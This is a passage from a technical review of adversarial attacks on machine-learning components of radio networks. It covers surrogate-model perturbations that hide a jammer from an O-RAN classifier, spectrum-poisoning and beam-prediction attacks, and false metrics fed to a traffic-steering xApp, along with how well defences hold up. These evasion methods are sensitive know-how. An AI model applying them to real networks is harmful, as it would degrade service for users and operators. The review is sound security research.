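For the interference classifier, the objection largely holds, since nobody has shown that a computed perturbation hides a jammer better or more discreetly than a saved spectrogram. Villa, Guerra and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion in *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*, from a survey of threats and experiments. They advise researchers to move away from "redundant ML adversarial examples" and test the less glamorous parts of the system, such as its internal interfaces.

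### Training a surrogate by observation

Besides withholding the model's weights, Gajjar and colleagues give their attacker no training data and no way to submit test inputs, so the surrogate has to learn from whatever passes through the network. The method has five steps:

1. Record spectrograms together with the labels the classifier gives them.
2. Divide the records into a training set and a validation set, with the same proportion of each label in both.
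3. Train several different networks to reproduce the labels. Lower the learning rate when progress stalls, and stop when the validation loss no longer improves.
4. Choose the network that agrees with the classifier most often on the validation set.
5. Compute perturbations on this surrogate.

The researchers collected 3,000 spectrograms, half of them with a jammer transmitting. At two spectrograms per second, an attacker would need 25 minutes to observe that many. Jamming may be rare in a live network, but an attacker who runs the jammer can produce the jammed examples.

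The attacker's task may have been easier than its stated lack of knowledge implies, because the surrogate probably learned from some of the same images as the classifier. The full data set contained 3,000 spectrograms, and the attacker observed 3,000. For the KPM classifier, the attacker observed only half of the 2,910 available records, but the surrogate matched 97.7% of the classifier's labels.

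The next table gives the spectrogram classifier's accuracy for each surrogate the attacker used. "Same design" means a new network with the classifier's architecture, trained on the observed labels.

| Surrogate | Agreement with the classifier | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | FGSM, ε = 0.5 | Universal, ε = 0.1 | Universal, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design | 98.9% | 22.0% | 1.7% | 90.2% | 35.8% |
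| DenseNet121 | 99.6% | 87.2% | 22.1% | 98.8% | 37.3% |
| ResNet50 | 98.8% | 70.7% | 25.8% | 96.3% | 76.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 82.8% | 89.9% | 38.2% | 96.9% | 59.8% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 97.2% | 47.2% | 99.2% | 72.0% |

An attacker who doesn't know the classifier's design needs a larger perturbation. At ε = 0.1, FGSM reduced accuracy to 22% with a surrogate of the same design, but accuracy stayed at 71% or higher with every other surrogate. Gajjar and colleagues report that their black-box attack needed an ε only 0.09 larger than a white-box attack, which presumably refers to universal perturbations. Interpolating between their FGSM results gives 50% accuracy at about ε = 0.06 with the same design and 0.26 with DenseNet121.

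A surrogate that reproduces the classifier's labels well does not necessarily produce effective perturbations. DenseNet121 agreed with the classifier slightly more often than the surrogate with the classifier's own architecture did, yet its FGSM perturbations were much weaker. ResNet50 matched 98.8% of the labels and the single-layer network matched 62.3%, but ResNet50's universal perturbation did less damage at ε = 0.5. Two models can agree on ordinary spectrograms and still have different gradients. Choosing the surrogate by agreement, as in step 4, is therefore unreliable, though an attacker who can't test perturbations on the real classifier has few other ways to choose.

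At the same ε, a universal perturbation does less damage than FGSM but also changes the image less. The researchers therefore compared universal perturbations at ε = 0.5 with FGSM at ε = 0.2, settings at which FGSM changes the image somewhat more on average. The universal perturbations did more damage with DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and the single-layer network, but less with ResNet50 and with the same design.

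### Perturbations that arrive too late

FGSM took 1.4 seconds to compute one perturbation with MobileNetV2 and 4 seconds with DenseNet121. Gajjar and colleagues calculate that the attacker would therefore miss 64.5% of spectrograms with MobileNetV2 and 87.5% with DenseNet121. These percentages are consistent with a new spectrogram arriving every half second. At that rate, an attacker using DenseNet121 would alter only one of the eight spectrograms that arrive in four seconds. PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack took far longer than FGSM.

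The true shares could be even higher. The classifier fetches the newest spectrogram, so after 1.4 seconds it should already have labelled the one the attacker computed the perturbation for. The paper does not explain how the remaining 35.5% of perturbations arrive in time. The attacker could add the perturbation to a later spectrogram, but FGSM perturbations for raw signals were much less effective when Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler applied them to other inputs.

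However, a better implementation might be much faster. MobileNetV2 is a compact network designed for phones, so much of the 1.4 seconds may be software overhead. A smaller surrogate could also reduce the time. FGSM with the single-layer network left the classifier's accuracy at 47.2% for ε = 0.5, but the paper gives no FGSM time for this network. The measurements show only that FGSM was too slow with two surrogates on the researchers' equipment, not that all input-specific attacks are too slow for an xApp.

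With a universal perturbation, the malicious xApp only has to read each new spectrogram, add the perturbation and write the result back before the classifier fetches it. The Shared Data Layer can notify apps of changes, so the attacker would know when to act. But if the classifier receives the same notification, the two apps race for the data. The researchers treat the universal perturbation as fast enough and do not report how often the classifier fetched the original spectrogram first.

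### From missed spectrograms to slower traffic

The accuracy figures for FGSM cover only the spectrograms that the attacker managed to alter. In live operation, the classifier also labels the ones the attacker missed. If m is the share missed and the classifier is right about 98% of those, then

live accuracy = m × 98% + (1 − m) × accuracy on altered spectrograms

For FGSM with MobileNetV2 at ε = 0.5, this gives 0.645 × 98% + 0.355 × 38.2% = 77%. The last column below is calculated from the published figures, not measured, and assumes that universal perturbations always arrive in time.

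| Attack, ε = 0.5 | Accuracy on altered spectrograms | Share missed | Calculated live accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, DenseNet121 | 22.1% | 87.5% | 89% |
| FGSM, MobileNetV2 | 38.2% | 64.5% | 77% |
| Universal, MobileNetV2 | 59.8% | 0% | 60% |
| Universal, DenseNet121 | 37.3% | 0% | 37% |

Accounting for speed reverses the ranking of the attacks by damage. FGSM with DenseNet121 does the most damage to each spectrogram it alters but the least overall, because it is too slow to alter every spectrogram. With MobileNetV2, FGSM would have to compute each perturbation in about 0.8 seconds, so that it missed no more than 36% of spectrograms, to match the universal perturbation.

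The 98% is assumed, based on the accuracy Chiejina and colleagues measured for their version of the classifier. The classifier in the later study may have been slightly better, since it still scored 99.7% under the weakest attack. Using 99.7% instead would raise the two FGSM results by about one percentage point.

Gajjar and colleagues then tested MobileNetV2's perturbations on a radio link much like the earlier testbed. A user device sent data to the base station while a jammer transmitted, and the classifier's label again determined whether the base station used adaptive or fixed MCS. With no attack, the classifier detected the jammer and the base station used adaptive MCS. The universal perturbation hid the jammer, so the base station used fixed MCS, and the link had a higher BLER and lower throughput. FGSM had a weaker and less consistent effect because the classifier often received unaltered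 spectrograms and labelled them correctly.

The attack that should cause more wrong labels, according to the calculation, also did more harm to the traffic. This comparison is valuable because the attacker used the same surrogate and radio conditions both times. The researchers also plotted the MCS, the decision that connects the label to the traffic.

The size of the effect is harder to judge because the text describes the curves for all three measures without giving averages and does not state which ε the attacker used in this trial. The choice of ε matters because MobileNetV2's accuracy under the universal perturbation was 99.3% at ε = 0.05 but 84.7% at ε = 0.3. The trial also did not include runs with saved clean spectrograms, with random changes of equal size, or with adaptive MCS throughout.

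An accuracy of 60% can also be consistent with an attack that hid the jammer, because accuracy averages over clean and jammed inputs. If the perturbation left 98% of clean spectrograms correctly labelled, an overall accuracy of 59.8% would mean that the classifier missed the jammer in 78% of the jammed ones. FGSM altered only 35.5% of spectrograms, so even if every alteration worked, the classifier would have missed the jammer no more than about 37% of the time. The gap between the attacks during jamming could therefore be wider than the gap between their live accuracies of 60% and 77%. Separate error rates for clean and jammed spectrograms would show whether it is.

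DenseNet121 might have done still more damage. The researchers did not use it in the network trial because FGSM was too slow with it, but a universal perturbation is prepared in advance and so avoids this delay. At ε = 0.5, DenseNet121's universal perturbation reduced accuracy to 37.3%, compared with 59.8% for MobileNetV2's.

### Switching off cells at peak load

An rApp gives the attacker much more time. Gajjar and colleagues also attacked an rApp that saves power by switching cells off when demand is low. Each sector has a wide-area coverage cell and two smaller capacity cells that add bandwidth. A convolutional network takes as input the share of each cell's radio resources that users occupied over the last twelve time steps. It then selects one of six actions, which switch either capacity cell or both on or off.

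There are six possible actions and the attacker wants a particular wrong one, so the researchers used a targeted universal perturbation. They trained and tested on 40 days of load data from a city's mobile network, recorded every 15 minutes.

| Surrogate, ε = 0.5 | Agreement with the rApp | Chosen wrong action | Any wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design | 99.8% | 78.6% | 95.3% |
| MobileNet | 99.6% | 68.8% | 90.0% |
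| ResNet | 99.8% | 59.1% | 89.6% |
| Single layer | 84.5% | 32.7% | 68.5% |
| DenseNet | 99.4% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

Smaller changes succeeded much less often. At ε = 0.1, MobileNet's perturbation produced the chosen action 14.6% of the time. A larger ε did not always help. DenseNet's success rate for the chosen action fell from 1.7% at ε = 0.1 to zero at ε = 0.2. The researchers suggest that clipping the altered values to the valid range may have weakened the perturbation.

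PGD with DenseNet produced the chosen action more often than the universal perturbation but took 29.75 minutes for 500 inputs, or about 3.6 seconds each. Gajjar and colleagues consider this impractical for an attack on thousands of cells. It would be fast enough for a smaller attack, since the attacker could process about 250 inputs in the 15 minutes between readings, and more with additional computers.

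The researchers measured the effect on service in Keysight's RICtest, a commercial emulator that simulates cells and users for testing controllers. The simulated network had three coverage cells with 10 users each and six capacity cells with up to 55 users each. During peak load, the attack switched off two capacity cells. Their users moved to the overlapping coverage cell, and download throughput dropped suddenly. If both capacity cells were full and in the same sector, that sector's coverage cell would have gone from 10 users to 120.

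This attack needs no jammer because the wrong decision itself removes capacity, so the link between decision and harm is simpler than in the MCS experiments. The paper shows the fall in throughput as a curve, without giving a percentage or the number of users who lost their connections. The success rates come from the city's data, while the throughput result comes from a successful attack in the emulator, so they do not show how often an attempted attack would cause such a drop.

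An attacker who wants a power-saving app to switch off a busy cell could simply replace the cell's load figures with those from a quiet night instead of perturbing them. Either method would fail if the base station checked the command against its own load record and refused to switch off a busy cell.

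## Evidence from spectrum access, beam selection and traffic steering

The attack on the power-saving rApp needed no jammer because the wrong output itself removed capacity. Other learned models have similarly direct control over a network, with outputs that determine whether a radio transmits, where a base station aims its signal or which cell serves a phone. Their errors affect users in few steps, so these models can offer a cleaner test of the later premises than the MCS loop.

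The tests themselves are less realistic, however. *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning* (Sagduyu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of test: simulations, where software replaces the radios and the channel; emulations, where real radios transmit over virtual channels; and over-the-air tests, where both are real. The attacks described here were all simulated, though one used data recorded in an emulator and another connected a simulated radio network to real controller software.

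### Making an idle channel look busy

When a transmitter shares a channel, a missed signal leads to a collision, and a false alarm costs the transmitter its turn.

Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, simulated a channel divided into time slots. Another user occupied about 80% of the slots. The transmitter measured the received power during the first tenth of each slot, and a neural network used the ten latest measurements to label the slot "busy" or "idle". If the label was "idle", the transmitter sent data for the rest of the slot, and the receiver acknowledged the data if it arrived.

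The attacker cannot see these labels but can detect the acknowledgements, so the attacker trains a second network to predict which slots will end in an acknowledgement, using power measurements at the attacker's own position. In the simulation, this network missed 4 of 95 successful transmissions and wrongly predicted success in 8 of the other 405 slots. When the network predicts a success, the attacker transmits during the short sensing period to make the idle channel look busy.

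The researchers compared this attack with two others. One uses the same amount of energy to jam data transmission instead. Data transmission takes up nine times as much of each slot as sensing, so this attack can jam only a ninth of the slots. The other jams the sensing period while the transmitter collects new training data. The new data then contain high power readings labeled "idle", so the retrained network often mistakes the other user's signal for a free channel.

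In the table, throughput is the number of successful transmissions divided by the number of idle slots. The accuracy figures are calculated from the paper's counts over 500 slots.

| Attack | Idle slots labelled "busy" | Busy slots labelled "idle" | Accuracy | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 96 | 2 of 404 | 99.6% | 98.96% |
| Jam the sensing period | 93 of 96 | 1 of 404 | 81.2% | 3.13% |
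| Corrupt the retraining data | 21 of 110 | 69 of 390 | 82.0% | 87.27% |
| Jam the data | 0 of 96 | 2 of 404 | 99.6% | 41.67% |

The network's accuracy was almost the same whether the attacker jammed the sensing period or corrupted the retraining data, but throughput was 28 times as high after the corrupted retraining. The two attacks caused opposite errors, which the expected-service formula would weight differently. Corrupted retraining mainly hurts the other user, because the transmitter sent data in 69 busy slots instead of 2. The simulation does not measure that user's losses, and it counts eight of the transmissions in busy slots as successes. Without those eight, throughput would be 80%.

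The attack on the sensing period also separates the harm caused by wrong labels from the harm caused by direct interference, which most radio attacks mix. The attacker is silent while the transmitter sends data, so throughput fell because wrong labels made the transmitter lose its turns, not because of direct interference. This clearly demonstrates, at least in simulation, that wrong labels alone can stop traffic. Jamming the data, by contrast, more than halved throughput without changing any labels.

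The simulated attack is much weaker evidence about adversarial perturbations. The attacker computes no gradient and transmits at the same power as the other user. Under the simulation's signal-loss rule, the attacker's signal reaches the transmitter with about five times the power of the noise. A simple power threshold could also mistake that signal for a busy channel, so the attack does not depend on a weakness specific to neural networks. The attacker uses its own neural network only to choose when to transmit, which saves energy. The energy budget in the comparison was large enough for an attacker without any model to jam every sensing period.

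The transmitter also had only one channel. With a second one, it could have moved there instead of waiting.

*Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2021) later applied the same idea in a simulation of a 5G base station that shares a US band with radar. A separate sensor monitors the band for radar, and a spectrum access system signals whether the base station may transmit. The sensor's neural network missed 5.6% of busy periods and never classified an idle channel as busy. Jamming the data reduced throughput by 19.08%, compared with 100% when the same energy was used to jam the sensing periods.

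The 100% figure appears to be based on the assumption that the base station loses its turn whenever a sensing period is jammed, whereas 3 of 96 idle slots survived in the earlier simulation. On the other hand, a false radar detection could do harm for longer than one slot, because the spectrum access system can order the base station off the channel.

### Surrogates trained in another place

Both simulations placed the attacker about as far from the other user as the target was. The distances were equal in the 2019 simulation and 1,010 and 1,000 metres in the 5G one. The attacker therefore trained on signals about as strong as those the target received. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) simulated an attacker placed elsewhere in *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers*.

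The attacker wanted the transmitter to misread a busy channel as idle and cause a collision. This is harder than causing the opposite error, because extra power can make an idle channel look busy, but hiding a signal requires cancelling part of it. The target was a convolutional network that labelled 16 I/Q samples as "signal" or "noise". The attacker trained a surrogate on signals received at their own position and used it to compute a targeted gradient perturbation. In most tests, the attacker also knew the channel to the target and the exact input the target received.

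Kim and colleagues first moved the attacker away from the target while keeping its distance from the signal's source fixed, and the attack needed more power. They then moved the attacker away from the source while keeping its distance from the target fixed, and the attack's maximum success rate fell. Under the simulation's formula, a signal received one and a half times as far away has about a third of the amplitude, so a surrogate trained farther from the source learns from much weaker examples. A surrogate trained at half the target's distance from the source did better than one trained at the same distance as the target. The stronger signals may have made it easier to learn the difference between signal and noise.

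More power helped only up to a point. To cancel a signal with an amplitude of 1, a perturbation needs an amplitude of −1. At −2, it leaves a signal as strong as the original but with the opposite sign. An attacker with the target's weights could calculate the right power to avoid overshooting, but an attacker who calculated it from the surrogate did worse than one who used full power. Success dropped again when attackers had to compute the perturbation from the signal they received instead of the one the target received.

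In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, adding hidden layers to the surrogate made almost no difference. But in the controller experiments of Gajjar and colleagues, FGSM was considerably weaker against a classifier of unfamiliar design, although the attacker had the same spectrograms as the classifier. For an attacker outside the network, differences in the received signals may matter more than differences in design, but Kim and colleagues varied the design of only one small network.

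They measured how often the label changed, but not how many collisions followed. They also assumed that the attacker had the correct training labels. Among the spectrum access simulations, some measured throughput and one computed perturbations, but none did both.

### Choosing a beam from a few measurements

Millimetre-wave signals, which 5G uses for its highest data rates, fade quickly with distance. The base station therefore concentrates its power in a narrow beam and must find the right direction for each phone. Khan, Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders*, define the best beam as the one that maximises

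|hᴴ·w|²

where h lists the channels from the base station's antennas to the phone, w lists the phase shifts that form the beam, and the superscript H denotes the conjugate transpose. The product adds up the antennas' contributions at the phone. It is largest when they arrive in step.

The conventional method tries every beam in turn and picks the strongest, which takes time and must be repeated as the phone moves. A neural network can instead predict the best beam from a few readings of signal strength. For example, if beams 3 and 5 are equally strong and all other readings are weak, the unmeasured beam 4 probably points toward the phone. In simulation, Khan and colleagues' method needed 89.8% fewer measurements than trying every beam.

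Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based mmWave Beam Prediction in 5G*, attacked a beam-prediction network in a simulated area of 50 by 50 metres. The base station had 24 beams, each about 15 degrees wide, and the phone's neural network chose among them using 12 readings. The attacker knew the network's weights and the exact readings. At powers between −40 and −20 dB relative to the signal, a gradient-based perturbation reduced accuracy far more than Gaussian or uniform noise did. At higher powers, the noise reduced accuracy about as much as the perturbation did.

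Every wrong beam lowers accuracy equally, but some would reduce a user's data rate more than others. The table uses invented signal-to-noise ratios and Shannon's formula for the highest possible data rate, log₂(1 + SNR).

| Selected beam | Signal-to-noise ratio | Highest rate, bits per symbol | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 20 dB | 6.66 | – |
| Slightly worse | 17 dB | 5.68 | 15% |
| Useless | −10 dB | 0.14 | 98% |

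The easiest errors to cause may also be the least harmful. A phone midway between two beams receives both about equally well, so a tiny change in the readings can switch the predicted beam with almost no loss of signal quality.

Kim and colleagues therefore tested a second attack, which targets the worst beam, then the second worst, and so on up to the kth worst. It succeeds only if the network picks one of those k beams. They tried k = 4, 8 and 12, and the attack succeeded less often when k was smaller. Noise levelled off at a success rate of about 50%, which is what random selection would give if half of the 24 beams counted as failures. The computed perturbation succeeded more often than noise, so it could steer the phone towards poor beams rather than just confuse the network.

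The paper states that the attack notably reduces data rates, but it reports only accuracy. A useless beam might also cause only a brief problem, since Khan and colleagues list recovery from beam failures among a network's normal procedures.

Carrying out the attack by radio would be harder than the simulation suggests. The perturbation for the first reading depends on all twelve readings, but the base station sends its test signals one beam at a time, so an attacker would have to predict the later readings. To lower a reading, the attacker would also have to cancel part of the test signal at the phone. A perturbation at −20 dB, spread evenly, changes each reading by only 0.04 dB. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the effective changes are too small for typical hardware to resolve, so a phone that rounds its readings could erase many of them.

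*Adversarial Machine Learning Security Problems for 6G* (2021) reports another simulated attack, in which FGSM raised a beam predictor's mean squared error from 0.00021 to 0.00843. This 40-fold increase means the typical error grew about sixfold. Prediction error alone is not enough to determine whether the resulting beams were slightly off or useless.

### False reports to a traffic-steering xApp

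Two further attacks target models that allocate users or radio resources without classifying any signal. They can show whether false input changes a network's decision and, if the researchers measure it, whether the new decision changes the service. They do not show how easily a perturbation flips an interference label or whether the perturbation survives transmission.

APATE, the attack by Aizikovich and colleagues, exploits traffic steering, which assigns each phone to a cell. One xApp identifies phones with unusually poor service. Another forecasts the service quality each phone would get from neighbouring cells. It uses vector autoregression, a statistical method that predicts several metrics from their recent values. The steering xApp then moves the phone to a neighbouring cell if the forecast for that cell is good enough.

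The attacker operates one cell in a network that several companies share, and earns money for each phone served. The attacker trains a substitute for the forecasting model and searches for small changes to the cell's reported metrics that raise the forecast to a higher category, such as from "average" to "good". The search method, HopSkipJump, needs only the model's outputs. The cell then reports the altered metrics.

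Aizikovich and colleagues tested this with open-source O-RAN controller software and a simulated network of six cells and 50 moving phones. Each run with an attack started from the same conditions as a run without an attack. The malicious cell served 10.61 phones on average instead of 4.27, an increase of 148.5%. The paper gives the increase as 248.5%, but that figure is the ratio of the two averages. When two cells attacked at once, they gained 54% and 146%, and one non-malicious cell lost half of its phones.

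This is good evidence that false metrics can pass through a complete control loop and change its decisions. The researchers did not measure users' service, so it is unclear whether users suffered. In the run with one attacker, the malicious cell started as the emptiest and the cell that lost the most phones started as the fullest, so the attack made the load somewhat more even. Some phones may have ended up with a weaker signal but a less crowded cell. It is easier to infer that the honest operators lost income than that users lost speed.

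The experiment also does not include a run in which the cell simply reports falsely excellent figures, so it is unclear whether the computed changes attract more phones than this simpler method would.

### Learned resource allocation

*Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on an xApp that divides radio resources among users. The xApp uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. Its training data came from 89 hours of experiments on Colosseum, a large radio emulator, but the attack was simulated, with four base stations and 40 users.

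The researchers envisage attacks in which fake or compromised phones send false reports and noise. In the test, they altered the model's input with full knowledge of its weights. Their "policy infiltration attack" resembles PGD but stops once the model's output changes. They compared it with FGSM at the same perturbation limit, ε = 0.01. The table gives data rates in megabits per second.

| Service | No attack | FGSM | Policy infiltration | Reported loss under policy infiltration |
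|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 3.39 | 3.01 | 2.36 | 29% |
| Sensors | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 22% |
| Low-latency traffic | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 40% |

The headline loss of 40% is calculated from a fall from 0.05 to 0.03, and both numbers are heavily rounded. The unrounded loss could be anywhere from 22% to 55%. The loss for video, about 30%, is more reliable. For sensors, the printed rates give a loss of 14%, and rounding cannot explain the reported 22%.

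The attack also lowered packet delivery from 82.58% to 22.26%, a drop of about 60 percentage points. The paper reports a drop of up to 77.74% because it subtracts the delivery rate under attack from 100% instead of from the rate without an attack. FGSM left delivery almost unchanged at 82.01%, which suggests that the size of the perturbation alone does not explain the damage. A test with random perturbations of equal size would have strengthened this comparison.

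"Packet delivery" here means the share of attempted resource allocations that succeeded, not the share of packets that reached users. The number of successful allocations fell by 82%, far more than any of the data rates did, and Ergu and colleagues do not explain the difference. They also took their measurements from the log of the model's rewards, which the system computed from the altered input during the attack. Some of the reported loss may therefore exist only in the falsified log, not in the service users received.

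## Whether defences restore the label or the service

Most defences against adversarial perturbations are designed to keep the classifier's labels correct, and most tests of them measure only accuracy. Among the experiments below, only the one by Chiejina and colleagues also measured traffic. A network can also protect its users without repairing the classifier, by limiting the effects of a wrong label.

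### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds perturbed inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data. In its standard form, training solves

minimise over θ: average of [ max over δ within ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights. PGD searches for the worst perturbation of each example, and the weights then change to reduce the loss on it. With ten PGD steps, each training step needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

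How well adversarial training protects a classifier depends on which perturbations the training includes. Chiejina and colleagues trained on perturbations with ε = 0.02 and tested with values up to 0.1. The defence barely helped the spectrogram classifier and partly helped the KPM classifier. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* describes training the same spectrogram classifier on 1,500 clean spectrograms and 10,500 altered ones, at seven values of ε from 0.02 to 0.5. This broader training worked better than distillation, which Chiejina and colleagues had found to be the better defence.

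### Defensive distillation

A classifier's last layer converts its raw scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, which can include a temperature T:

P(i, T) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

In defensive distillation, a "teacher" network trains at a high temperature, which makes its output probabilities more even. A "student" network of the same design then learns to reproduce these probabilities, which contain more information than the labels alone and can show, for example, that a spectrogram is a borderline case. Chiejina and colleagues gave the teacher's probabilities a weight of 0.9 in the student's loss and the true labels 0.1.

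Under attack, the classifiers defended with distillation reached 96% accuracy on spectrograms and 98.3% on KPMs. On the radio testbed, throughput was close to its level without an attack, and BLER also improved. Distillation therefore restored both the label and the service against these attacks. The paper shows the network results only as curves, as it does for the attacks.

Accuracy stayed surprisingly high at every ε tested, and the distilled KPM classifier did slightly better under attack than the original had done without one (97.9%). This can happen when a network is robust, but also when the attack is badly matched to the defence. The paper does not state whether the researchers recomputed the perturbations for the distilled networks. If they reused the old ones, the test shows only that perturbations made for one network failed to transfer to another. If they recomputed them, distillation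 may have hidden the gradient.

In the original version of the defence, the student also trains at the high temperature, and the temperature drops to 1 only when the network goes into use. Suppose a two-label network trains at T = 20 until its scores differ by 120. At T = 20, the wrong label has a probability of 0.25%. At T = 1, the probability falls to about 8 × 10⁻⁵³, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then also zero and gives FGSM and PGD no direction for a perturbation, although lowering the temperature doesn't change which label the network assigns to any input.

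Chiejina and colleagues describe a student that trains at T = 1, so this effect may not explain their result. They tested only FGSM and five-step PGD, and they list the Carlini-Wagner attack among the attacks they have yet to try. That attack works on the raw scores, which do not vanish in this way.

### Computing the gradient elsewhere

An attacker who trains a surrogate doesn't need the defended network's gradient. The surrogate learns where the decision boundary lies from the defended network's labels, and its own gradients are intact. Gajjar and colleagues give this as the likely reason their attack overcame distillation.

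The attack counted as successful when it cut the classifier's accuracy to 50%. Distillation increased the average change to the spectrogram that the attack needed to succeed by 0.05, on a scale where 1 appears to be a pixel's full range. Adversarial training increased it by 0.16, to 0.35, which implies that the attack needed a change of about 0.19 with no defence and 0.24 with distillation.

Adversarial training therefore made the attack much more conspicuous, since a change of 0.35 per pixel is more than ten times the change that Chiejina and colleagues could already see. But the test favoured the defence, because the training examples came from DenseNet121, the same surrogate design that the attacker used, and a real defender would have to guess that design. Adversarial training also reduced targeted attacks on the power-saving rApp more than distillation did overall, although distillation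 did better at small ε. Gajjar and colleagues did not run either defence on a live link, so the effect on throughput is unknown.

### Denoising and meta-learning

Denoising leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans its input. In their 2026 study of modulation recognition, Liu and colleagues trained a network on mixtures of clean signals and random noise,

x_t = t·x + (1 − t)·noise

and taught it to recover the clean signal x. In use, the network receives a signal together with an assumed value of t. A lower value makes it remove more, including useful detail. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on 24 modulations.

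| Assumed t | Clean signals | PGD, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 37.7% | 39.0% | 36.7% |
| 0.80 | 53.5% | 45.0% | 38.6% |
| 0.85 | 70.0% | 42.3% | 37.1% |
| 0.90 | 80.4% | 37.9% | 34.1% |

Liu and colleagues chose t = 0.85 as a compromise. At this setting, the denoiser was more accurate than adversarial training on both clean and attacked signals, and it took 1.21 GPU-hours to train, while adversarial training took 14.68. Compared with t = 0.90, however, it loses 10.4 percentage points of accuracy on clean signals and gains 4.4 under PGD at ε = 0.1. Its average accuracy is therefore higher than at t = 0.90 only if more than 70% of signals are under such an attack.

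The tests also appear to leave out an attacker who knows about the denoiser. At ε = 0.1 and t = 0.85, accuracy was higher under AutoAttack (46.7%) than under PGD, even though AutoAttack combines four attacks, including improved versions of PGD, and should do at least as much damage. This would make sense if the researchers computed the perturbations for the classifier alone and denoised the perturbed signals afterwards. The denoiser is a neural network, so an attacker who had its weights could compute gradients through both the denoiser and the classifier.

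In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift*, Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues (2025) address attacks that the defender has not seen. They use meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks. Each task pairs one of five attack methods with one of eleven surrogate designs. They train the network for a few steps on part of a task's data, then update its starting weights according to how well the adjusted network does on the rest. They use 50 of the 55 pairs for training and test on the other five, using a second data set with more difficult radio channels.

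Guessing among seven modulations gives an error rate of 85.7%. Ordinary adversarial training reduced the error to 66.0% and meta-learning to 53.6%. When the network could also adapt to the new data set using unlabelled signals and ten labelled examples of each modulation, the error fell to 39.1%. The test attacks were new pairings of method and surrogate, but every method had appeared in training with another surrogate, because each belonged to eleven pairs and the test used only five pairs. Owfi and colleagues don't report the error on the new data set without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the 39.1% came from the perturbations.

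### CITADEL: detectors that cover one another

A network can also check whether an input is abnormal instead of trying to label it correctly. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *CITADEL*, built such a system to detect jamming in industrial Wi-Fi sensor networks. It uses the channel estimates that receivers already compute for each subcarrier, in windows of 32 packets, or about eight seconds.

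A neural network with only 1,362 parameters on each sensor checks every window and forwards suspicious ones to a more powerful computer, where a classifier labels them as clean or as one of three types of jamming. The system also computes three anomaly scores for each forwarded window. The first measures how much the classifier's answer changes when the window is rebuilt from patterns learned in training. The second rises when the classifier is unsure, and the third measures how far the window lies from typical examples of each class. If the average of the three scores is too high, the system reports an unknown threat.

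Without an adversarial attack, CITADEL detected all jamming of the types it had trained on, and it flagged 97.1% of windows as anomalous across 15 types it had not seen. It raised false alarms on 0.4% of clean windows. At four windows per second, that would be nearly 1,400 false alarms a day for each sensor, though many would overlap. Responding automatically to every alarm could do harm.

Bouferroum and colleagues then gave an attacker full knowledge of the system and let PGD change each subcarrier by up to 1 dB in amplitude and 10° in phase. In the worst case, a sweeping jammer, the classifier labelled 2.3% of windows as clean because of the perturbation. The anomaly scores caught 74.9% of those, so 0.57% of all windows went undetected. When the attacker had half the perturbation budget or less, no windows went undetected.

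The researchers explain this result by noting that the gradients for different parts of the system were almost perpendicular. They argue that no perturbation could serve both purposes. But perpendicular directions do not oppose each other, so under the linear approximation an attacker could split a fixed total power equally between them and get 71% of the full effect in each. The gradients may also be a poor guide over larger distances, so their angle is weak evidence that the parts cannot fail together.

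Other attacks with the same budget did much better than PGD:

| Attack on CITADEL | Windows that escaped |
|---|---|
| PGD with full knowledge, sweeping jammer | 0.57% |
| Square Attack (random changes guided by the system's answers), sweeping jammer | 4.4% |
| Square Attack, hardest unfamiliar jammer | 11.7%, compared with about 5% without an attack |
| Magmaw (a trained perturbation generator), sweeping jammer | 57.9% |

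An attacker with full knowledge could use any of these methods, so 0.57% is the worst case only for gradient-based attacks. Magmaw succeeded mainly by fooling the small network on the sensor, which then forwarded nothing. Bouferroum and colleagues do not consider this a security breach, because they expect any jamming strong enough to harm the link to be caught. That is a claim about service, but they did not measure packet loss or throughput. They also added the perturbations digitally, under limits meant to imitate a radio channel.

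One remedy would be to skip the first check and send every window to the second stage. In tests without perturbations, this left detection almost unchanged. Processing a clean window would then use about 89 millijoules instead of an average of 14, based on the paper's measurements on its edge computer.

### What the tests covered

| Defence | Did the attack take the defence into account? | Was service measured? |
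|---|---|---|
| Distillation (Chiejina and colleagues) | Not stated | Yes: throughput and BLER |
| Distillation and adversarial training (Gajjar and colleagues) | Yes, through a surrogate | No |
| Denoising (Liu and colleagues) | Apparently not | No |
| Meta-learning (Owfi and colleagues) | No, the perturbations came from separate surrogates | No |
| CITADEL (Bouferroum and colleagues) | Yes | No |

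No experiment measured service under an attack adapted to the defence. The throughput result for distillation is encouraging but uncertain, because the later surrogate attack might have lowered throughput again.

### The cost of defending and the limits of detection

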